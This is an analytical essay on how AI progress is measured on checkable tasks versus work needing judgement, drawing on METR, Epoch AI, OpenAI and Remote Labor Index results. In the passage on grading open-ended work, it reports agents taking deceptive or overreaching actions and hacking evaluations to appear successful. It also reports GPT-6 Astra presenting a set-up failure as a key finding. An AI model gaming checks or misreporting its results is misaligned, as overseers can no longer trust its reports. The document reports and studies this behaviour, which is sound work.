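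Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a program for analysing evolutionary trees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for editing dates. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so by its standard those versions didn't solve the task.

Some programs were too hard for any of the models to rebuild, and models struggled most with one of these, the code-checking tool ruff. So clear goals and good tests don't make every long task feasible. Models had probably seen the original code of many of these programs in training, since it is public. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of memorising and failed on others they seemed to remember. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have raised the scores.

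Long attempts are expensive here too. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, enough for a million attempts at a 10,000-token exercise. A company can afford a few $2,600 runs to test a model, but training on thousands of them would cost millions of dollars.

### Where progress sped up

If practice on checkable tasks drives progress, progress should have accelerated when companies greatly increased that practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this acceleration in four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted several curves to earlier results and compared how well each predicted later ones.

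Progress on the first three measures sped up, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the exact size of the speedup is uncertain.

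Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. Over the same few months, companies also began letting models use more computing power on each answer and write out their reasoning first, and the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

Epoch AI warned that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies had set out to improve performance. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up at all.

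WeirdML showed no acceleration even though its tasks are checkable. Models write code to classify data, and a program measures how often the classifications are right. But they get only five attempts and no outside tools, which is unlike how companies have recently been training them. The gains from training may depend on how closely a task resembles what models practiced, in which case being checkable isn't enough. Or the result may mean very little, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

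### What carries over to other work

Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to tasks that are harder to check. An agent that has learned to test its assumptions while fixing bugs might also test them while planning research. If habits like that transfer well enough, companies won't need an automatic check for every kind of work.

The best evidence for this comes from robotics. In August 2025, Clark reports, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 was completely unable to do a set of tasks with a four-legged robot on its own. People working with Claude completed the set in 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills and attributed the gain to general scaling.

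That is a large gain in an area nobody was trying to improve, but anyone can see whether a robot has fetched a ball, and much of the work is writing code to control it. The improvement spread to another subject where results can be checked, not to work that needs judgement.

The autumn's mathematics papers come closer to testing that second kind of transfer, because each contains both a proof, which a computer can check for correctness, and an explanation, which only a reader can judge. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why the known obstacles to using it didn't apply, and many of the citations were irrelevant. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.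 It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof but gave up on the result, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

So the ability to find proofs that experts had missed for decades did not bring the ability to explain them. This isn't a controlled experiment, and the companies may have put little effort into the writing. A proof that long might also be unreadable whoever wrote it up. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future releases. But people could do better in at least one case. Within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two researchers posted their own proofs that aimed for simplicity. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, Lance Fortnow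 recommended starting with one of them.

### Marking against written criteria

Developers can also try to make work that has no clear right answer easier to check. Experts write a list of specific criteria, another model scores each attempt against them, and developers use the total score in training. Moshkovitz's complaints would convert easily into criteria such as whether the paper explains why each earlier result applies, whether every citation is relevant, and whether the main claims are stated in one place. A model could probably judge these more consistently than whether a paper is well written, and it could do so for thousands of papers a day.

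Training against a list of criteria should help with faults that experts can describe in advance. But a maths paper could meet every criterion on the list and still not help the reader understand why the proof works. As training raises scores on the listed criteria, other qualities might stay the same or get worse. A longer list helps, except where the important quality is one that experts can recognise but can't write down.

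The marking model also needs enough judgement to apply the criteria. It can easily check whether a research plan "states when the team should drop the question", but to check whether the plan "chooses a question worth six months", it has to solve the original problem itself. METR found that models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, which is a reason to doubt that they can mark that second kind of criterion well. A marker that is right more often than chance still provides some information, but training will also reinforce its consistent mistakes.

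### What benchmarks leave out

People who build benchmarks, like people who train models, want tasks that a program can mark. Automatic marking is cheap and gives the same answer every time, and it lets researchers compare models released years apart. As a result, benchmarks contain a lot of the work that training improves most. Companies also watch their benchmark scores and may train on similar tasks, which would widen the gap between benchmark results and performance on other work.

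A benchmark that includes only checkable work could greatly overstate a model's progress on a whole job. In an invented example, 40% of a job is checkable and 60% needs judgement. Over a year, a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on the checkable part and from 30% to 40% on the rest. The benchmark would show a gain of 40 percentage points, but the gain across the whole job would be 22 points.

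Lists of solved problems have their own selection effect, because failed attempts rarely make the news. AI might have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky considered that a reasonable suspicion until November, but he thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch. This answers the worry for mathematical problems, but not for research whose value nobody can check, because such work was never on those lists.

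Strict marking can also make models look worse than they are. MirrorCode counts a rebuilt program as a failure if it gets one test in 2,001 wrong, but a biologist analysing evolutionary trees would probably have been happy to use it.

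## How models do when no automatic test can settle the result

A biologist who accepts a rebuilt program with one obscure fault has decided that the fault doesn't matter for the work at hand. Agents in MirrorCode never have to make that kind of decision. Open-ended work involves many such decisions, and researchers mostly have to ask people to judge how well a model has made them.

### What open-ended work demands

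Steve Newman's account of Scalyr, in Second Thoughts, shows how much the team still had to decide after changing its goal. The engineers had to work out which parts of a complicated server system to change and divide the changes into manageable steps. They also had to identify the assumptions their plan depended on and find ways to test them early. A false assumption might waste a few weeks of work if the team discovers it in the second month, but several years if they discover it in the fourth year.

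Long-term consequences mattered far more at Scalyr than on Newman's earlier project, Google Docs. The Google Docs team put off many problems, which suited a four-month project. Scalyr ran on thousands of servers, and fixing its faults one by one would have been unsustainable. Newman learned to read through a month's operational problems and spot a pattern that would let the team remove a whole category of them with one change. A test that confirms today's fix works doesn't show that the same sort of fault has come up forty times, or that the fix will make next year's work harder.

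Sometimes the engineers even had to decide what to measure. Small changes to the code could slow the whole system down, and they needed a record of how work moved between servers to find out why. Recording everything would have produced more data than they could handle, so they had to guess where the trouble was and collect data only there.

People also get better at a particular project as they work on it. Scalyr's veterans became experts in that system's faults and wrote code that fitted its design without having to think about it. Newman adds a skill he calls metacognition, or stepping back to ask where the team keeps getting stuck and which of its methods are working. Such reflection is hardly worth the time on a small project.

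Newman argues that small projects don't teach the skills that large ones need. The habits that served him well on Google Docs, he says, would often have hindered him at Scalyr. He is disputing a view he found in an unpublished forecast, that an agent that can divide up a problem, notice its mistakes and make plans can keep applying the same skills, and so should move quickly from month-long projects to much longer ones.

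Results since then support the forecast for checkable work, where agents now finish programming jobs that would take people weeks. But MirrorCode removes most of the difficulties Newman lists. The agent doesn't choose the goal, it can test nearly any assumption by running the original program, and nobody has to maintain the result for ten years. So these successes neither confirm nor refute Newman's claim about projects like Scalyr.

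### Messy tasks and acceptable code

METR looked for an effect of this kind in its 2025 paper on time horizons. It gave the longer tasks one point for each of 16 properties that make real work messy, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, whether a mistake is irreversible, and whether the agent has to search for information. The average task scored about 3 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

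Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's tasks. This is evidence that models start lower on messier tasks but don't improve more slowly, at least within the narrow range of messiness that the tasks covered. If the trend continued, the success rate on a research paper with a messiness score of 12 would be more than 70 percentage points lower than on an average task, though nobody knows whether the trend stays linear that far beyond the data.

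A program still marked nearly all of those tasks. To find out what automatic marking misses, METR turned to maintainers, the people who run a software project and decide which changes to accept. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to accept without changes. The usual faults were inadequate testing, missing documentation and code that was hard to read or maintain. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

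METR published a larger comparison in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a project's code, and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests.

METR also mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Unadjusted approval rates would have made the models look considerably worse than they were, so METR expressed each model's rate as a share of that 68%. A model with 34% approval, for example, would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones.

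The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the automatic scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. METR treated this as only suggestive, and the comparison has the usual weakness of comparisons in percentage points.

The agents in the study also got one attempt each. When a human newcomer's change needs better documentation, the maintainer tells them, and they send a second version an hour later. Some of the rejected code probably needed only one round of comments, and an agent may be able to respond to those. The study measures how often unreviewed work is good enough, which is the right figure for full automation but too low for an agent with a reviewer.

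### Tasks with no tests underneath

Reviewing code requires relatively little judgement, because tests have already established that the code works. METR has since tried tasks where much less can be tested. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR set agents eight open-ended challenges in the first half of 2026, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

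Someone asked to mimic sunlight must first decide what would count as success. A lamp could match daylight's brightness, its mix of colours, or its changes between morning and evening, but matching all three may make the lamp too expensive to be useful. A report could be thorough and accurate about brightness even if brightness was the wrong thing to measure. Claude Mythos 5 had a similar problem in June, when it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

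METR combined the challenges with benchmarks, public evidence and information from AI companies about how they use agents. It concluded that when progress is easy to verify, agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. Stealth and predicting an adversary are hard to practise because the feedback comes from an opponent who may not reveal that anything has gone wrong.

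People who grade open-ended work also have to watch for cheating. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, either to finish them or to look as though they had. In some runs on long tasks that appeared successful, the agent had hacked the evaluation. A grader who reads only the final report may not notice that an experiment it describes was never run.

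Tasks that no automatic test can settle are still a small part of the evidence about any new model. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR ran only a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning.

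In their November 2026 update to METR's best-known series of measurements, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement. One is to design an evaluation of AI systems, which is close to METR's own daily work and requires several decisions that no program can check. The designer has to find an important ability that existing tests miss. The new test must be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not impossible, and its scoring must be difficult to cheat.

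The staff found none of the models' designs useful. But Newsroom America also quotes METR as describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, though a design may clear the bar by being competent enough to consider, even if METR wouldn't want to build it.

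If so, models are still at a low level on this task but have improved noticeably within a year. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the labels are verbal. Moving from clearly below a standard to slightly above it could be a large or small advance, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

The models also did poorly at grading philosophical arguments. This task takes few steps and fits easily into a context window, so neither accumulated errors nor lost information can explain much of the shortfall. Of METR's tests, this one comes closest to separating weak judgement from the other proposed causes of the gap, although philosophy may require unusually difficult judgements.

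### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In February 2026, researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job to AI. The models failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change before the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the exercise in October into a collection of regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Staff grade the output against each task's list of requirements, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task.

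The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that 65% of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under test could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. A person might have suspected the set-up, but GPT-6 Astra reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

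The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Fable 5.1 didn't draw the right lesson from the examples, which counts against the idea that models fail at such work only because nobody has told them what the organisation wants. A written rule ("one message per chart") might have helped, but then a person would have done the part that required judgement.

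In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported on six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

A model could meet an average of 82% of the requirements without finishing a single task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. It would need about a 93% chance on each to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation gives some idea of how a model can meet most of an employer's requirements and still leave somebody with work to fix on every job.

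The way Epoch selects tasks also partly explains why models have finished none of them. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a collection drops tasks once models can do them, only unsolved tasks will remain. The result also depends on the standard used, since two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not of an employee, at analysing a data centre.

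Hong found several recurring faults in how models handled the research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could explain some of the other faults. An agent can improve a draft by writing three versions and keeping the best, but only if it can tell which is best. If it consistently favours what it wrote first, more time and computing power won't help much.

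The two leading models score about equally on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. But on tasks from Epoch's real work, one met about 82% of the requirements and the other 65%. So an employer can't infer from benchmark scores how well a model will do work that people judge.

### When measurement can replace taste

An August 2026 study linked to Anthropic found that AI agents did better than experienced researchers at research. But another study from the same month, also linked to Anthropic, found that AI models were poor judges of which research to do.

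In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each fault could be measured, so an agent could try a remedy and check whether the fault became less common. The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

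An agent can win that kind of contest by testing many ideas, even if it chooses them poorly, as long as each test takes little effort and the measure is sound. Suppose 2% of an agent's ideas work, compared with 20% of an expert's. If the agent can test 100 ideas, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. An expert who has time to test three has a 49% chance.

If every test takes six months, the advantage shifts to the expert. With one try each, the agent has a 2% chance of success and the expert has 20%. A research team choosing its next project is closer to this situation, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) was designed to measure the ability to choose well between projects. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, models had to pick the one that experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random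 guessing and the paper's estimate of 77% for a human.

The difference between 60% and 77% grows when there are many proposals to choose from. Imagine that the team has eight candidate questions and compares them in pairs over three rounds, like a knockout tournament. The best question survives with a probability of 46% if each comparison is right 77% of the time, and 22% if each is right 60% of the time. Drawing one out of a hat gives 12.5%. (This assumes that all comparisons are equally difficult, when in practice the last round would probably be the hardest.)

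Newer models didn't do better. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of the newer models scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower, even though it reached the top of Epoch's index. Whatever the test measures has therefore not risen along with general ability.

With 92 pairs, though, luck has a large effect. The standard error is about five percentage points, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 50% to 70%. That range excludes the human estimate of 77% but only just includes 50%, the rate expected from pure guessing. Someone who guessed on every pair would score 45% or below about one time in six. Together, the August and November results are good evidence that models fall short of people on this test, but poor evidence that models have become worse.

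A deeper objection to *TASTE* is that it measures agreement with experts, not the quality of the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts might be right. The study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gives this some support, because it measured results and found that the experts' ideas did worse than the agents' best ones. But a model with better judgment than the experts would presumably agree with them on the obvious cases and disagree on the subtle ones. Scores near 50% look more like the result of having no consistent view of quality, or of judging by something irrelevant, such as how a proposal is written. Carrying out both proposals in each pair would settle the question, but that would require 184 research projects.

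### Lower scores or slower progress

The usual reason to distrust this evidence is that experts disagree about what is good, so a model's low score may be a poor measure of its ability. Disagreement does lower the highest score anyone can reach. The maintainers, for example, rejected a third of the human work that had already been accepted. Researchers can account for this by giving people the same test. When they did so with the maintainers, the philosophical arguments and the pairs of proposals, people still did better than the models. Epoch's designer also beat Fable 5.1 on the same brief, though that is a single example.

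These comparisons have different weaknesses, so they are less likely to share an error. The maintainers' reviews involve older models, *TASTE* has few pairs, and Epoch's staff judged work against their own habits, which an outsider might not share. The comparisons agree, which is a fairly strong reason to believe that models are worse than skilled people at work that needs judgement.

There is much less evidence that models improve more slowly on these tasks, because hardly anyone has graded the same tasks to the same standard at several dates. Epoch's two autumn rounds come close. If their tasks and requirements were comparable, Anthropic's best model improved from 65% with Fable 5.1 to about 82% with Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The apparent rate of progress therefore depends heavily on which company's models are compared.

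Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in mathematics and programming, but this doesn't show whether it also accelerated on judgement tasks. Models may have started improving faster on those tasks too, from a lower level, or they may have fallen further behind on them since 2024. METR's early messiness ratings point towards the first possibility and the maintainers' scores towards the second, but neither result is firm.

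Sample size is one obstacle that money could remove. A test like *TASTE* would need about 180 pairs per model to separate a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time by two standard errors. Using the same pairs for both models would reduce that number somewhat.

Changing standards are harder to deal with. Graders who have seen a year of better models may expect more, so that a design they would have praised in 2025 seems ordinary in 2026. Removing tasks that models have mastered has a similar effect, because it lowers the average score of every later model. Both would make progress look slower than it is. Researchers could correct for this by having the same people regrade old outputs, mixed in with new ones and human work, without telling them which is which.

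Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Regrading takes up the time of the same few experts who have to judge new models, which now appear every few weeks.

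## Success rates on real delegated work

AI companies also have evidence from their own researchers, who delegate work to agents all day. The records often show whether a task got done and whether a person had to step in, so the companies don't need a panel of graders. The tasks weren't designed as a test, and a company can go through the records again every few months.

### OpenAI's records

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without human help. It sorted the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. The rates below come from EconoTimes, and the last column shows the change in the odds of success.

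| Estimated human time | March | October | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

Both rates rose by about the same number of percentage points, but the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks. So OpenAI's records give no sign that agents are improving more slowly on longer tasks, at least between two and eight hours.

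In its September report, OpenAI says it used an AI agent to classify tasks as successes or failures and left out any whose outcome was uncertain. The human times are also estimates. The November comparison used an updated method, so its percentages can't be compared directly with those from September.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably overstates the agents' success rate, because it likely excludes much of the open-ended work. If a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at only 20% of those, the October success rate for all delegated tasks of that length would be about 40%, not 46%.

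Success also varied a great deal with the type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the inference and serving tasks as complex coding tasks.

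The difference between checkable work and judgement doesn't explain this gap well. A program can test whether serving code gives the right answers and how fast it runs, while someone watching a training run may have to decide whether an odd wobble in a graph is worth waking a colleague for. Serving code may be hard for agents because it takes specialist knowledge of the company's machines, or because those tasks are longer. The two percentages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

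Agents finish many more tasks with human help. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If those tasks needed the help, the total success rate was more than double the unassisted rate. For example, if agents finished 20% of tasks alone, they would have finished more than 40% with help available. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two methods. The report also counts a one-line correction and an hour of debugging equally as interventions.

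OpenAI's researchers had mixed opinions of the agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the report sampled, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents have started to contribute to the open-ended part of the work. But "helped generate" could mean that Codex proposed an idea, or that it ran an experiment in which a person noticed something.

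Agents that fail at more than half of these tasks can still be very useful. A survey asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%.

### From success rates to horizons

METR's formula, in which the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^b, gives a rough time horizon h for each month from that month's two success rates. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 at the first length and 0.15 at the second. The odds halved when the length doubled, so the slope b was 1. With that slope, the chance of success is even at 0.30 × 2.8 hours, so the time horizon was about 50 minutes.

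In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. That gives a slope of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes (34–66) | 2.2 hours (2.0–2.4) |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes (6–21) | 16 minutes (9–25) |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved.

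The second of those results is very fragile. A curve with two adjustable numbers always passes exactly through two points, so the good fit is not evidence that the curve is right. The 80% horizon is also far below two hours, and neither band contains tasks that short. The ranges in brackets show the effect of moving each month's two rates by one percentage point in opposite directions. The 80% horizon might have halved or quadrupled between March and October. The 50% horizon for October is more reliable because it falls inside the shorter band.

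Extended to tasks that take a person 24 working hours, the October curve gives a success rate of about 17%. This may explain how OpenAI could say in September that its automated research intern handled some tasks of a few days, even though agents working alone still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. An agent can sometimes complete a three-day task without doing so reliably. People also directed the intern, while the success rates cover only work done without help.

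### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam's November 2026 post argues that these records contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Naam converts models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) into the time horizons that METR would be expected to measure. For the same models, the converted horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

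The Google figure comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October 2026. A model card is a short document about how a developer built and tested a model.

Naam also compares the companies' horizons with that of the leading edge of AI as a whole, which he puts at 26.7 hours for 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies that their agents had 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the fitted curve. Because the two companies have different staff and agents but similar results, either figure is less likely to be a fluke, although similar ways of classifying tasks could produce similar errors.

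*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a rapid approach to superhuman AI. Its original projections are 111 times OpenAI's horizon and 114 times Google's. Naam concludes that people should now put more weight on records of real work than on extrapolated benchmarks.

One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the ECI may be the wrong index to start from. The conversion has to extend well beyond the task lengths at which METR's older tests were reliable, so 26.7 hours could be badly wrong. But the conversion would have to be off by a factor of 33 to account for the whole gap. That is five doublings, or about 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

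METR's own measurements also show a gap, without any conversion. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour on METR's tasks, four to six times the horizon that OpenAI's researchers were getting from newer models in October 2026. The closest match to the researchers' horizon is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks. So agents at OpenAI were about as reliable on delegated work in October as a leading model had been on METR's tests 20 months earlier.

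Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix a program when the fault is in a machine the agent can't access. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the same calculation would give a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over half an hour. The 80% horizon would then be twice as long, but that is only one of the five doublings between OpenAI's records and the benchmarks.

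An 80% success rate is a harsh standard for real work. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score exactly 80%. People might not reach 80%, but neither of OpenAI's two success rates comes with a human score on the same tasks.

Anthropic's models might also be well ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. That could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best models anywhere. It can't explain the 33-fold ratio, because both sides of that comparison use OpenAI's models. Naam mostly leaves Anthropic out of the analysis because the company hasn't published data of the same quality. He also criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of the company's research.

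It may be a more serious problem than these three that METR's hours are those of a skilled newcomer, while OpenAI's estimates may be for someone who already knows the company's code. If newcomers would need 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, Naam's 33-fold ratio would shrink to between about 2 and 7.

It isn't clear which kind of worker OpenAI had in mind. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a separate study of Codex users, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues estimated the time an "experienced human" would need, which could mean someone with experience of the field or of the particular project. METR's 5-to-18-fold range also comes from one small experiment. Still, a difference in how two organisations define an hour could account for most of the ratio.

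Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But the fitted example shows that a few percentages give only a very rough estimate of an 80% horizon. At 50%, the horizon on delegated tasks grew 2.6-fold from March to October, while METR's latest doubling time implies 3.8-fold growth over seven months. That would widen the gap by about half. But with the one-point changes in the table, growth on delegated tasks could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 4.2-fold, so it might have kept up with METR's trend.

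Naam therefore has good grounds for saying that agents are much less reliable on real tasks than their benchmark horizons suggest, but a ratio of 33 is too uncertain to use for forecasting.

### What people choose to delegate

Benchmark tasks stay the same from one model to the next, but the tasks people choose to delegate change as they learn what agents can do.

This could make progress look faster than it is. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report noted that the use of agents to monitor runs increased markedly between January and August.

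The mix of tasks could also have become harder. Once an agent handles routine repairs well, a researcher may give it a task that nobody would have trusted it with six months earlier. OpenAI says its researchers now delegate more high-level and long tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that among individual Codex users outside the company, the share who submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still have been vaguer than one in March.

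For this reason, OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in ability. A fairer test would give October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, with the files restored to their original state. The results would show how much the agents had improved, and the difference from the published rates would show how much the mix of tasks had changed.

Even a perfect correction would leave out the work that researchers never delegate. If they decide for themselves what to study, a 46% success rate on delegated tasks doesn't measure how well agents would make those decisions. The rate also comes from people who know these systems unusually well. Researchers at an AI company probably write better instructions than most office workers would, and they are quicker to recognise a task that will go wrong.

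### What Anthropic's 26% measures

According to Anthropic figures reported by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The company weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

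OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that people gave to agents, while Anthropic's percentage is a share of all its research and development work, so comparing the two doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better. Anthropic's method would give 26% if staff delegated 40 hours of every 100 and Claude led 65% of those, but also if they delegated all 100 hours and Claude led 26%. Claude would be far more dependable in the first case.

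The standards differ too. A task that an engineer supervised and corrected twice could count as led by Claude, but it wouldn't count as an unassisted success at OpenAI. Because Anthropic weights tasks by time, one 40-hour task counts as much as 40 one-hour tasks.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months also overstates how suddenly Claude improved. A task counts only when Claude does most of it. If Claude's share of a typical task rose from 45% to 55%, many tasks would start to count at once, although each had changed only a little. Staff might also have started giving Claude whole tasks that they used to hand over in pieces. The figure is better evidence of how Anthropic organises its work than of how often Claude succeeds.

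### Whole projects for paying clients

All these records come from companies that build AI. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that freelancers did for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark as 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The projects average at least 25 hours and about $600 each.

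An agent must complete each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The intended standard is work that a paying client would accept.

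The best score was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the scores of individual models:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
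| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | about 39 |

The scores are low but have risen quickly. The best agent's odds of success grew about 7.5-fold in nine months, faster than OpenAI found on either length of delegated task. Much of that growth depends on Fable 5, since with Opus 4.8 as the best model the odds would have grown 3.5-fold. The comparison with OpenAI's figures is also loose, because the index records the best model at each date, while OpenAI's figures average over the models its researchers used.

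GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval's bounded professional tasks, but GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, produced good enough work on only about one freelance project in sixteen.

Much of this difference could arise because a project contains several tasks and the client needs all of them done properly. If every project had five equally hard parts, and success on one part didn't affect the others, an agent that did each part acceptably 48% of the time would complete 2.5% of projects. One that managed 69% per part would complete 16%, and one that managed 90% would complete 59%. So an agent can become good at most parts of a job well before it can deliver many whole jobs, and further gains on the parts then steeply raise the share of projects it completes.

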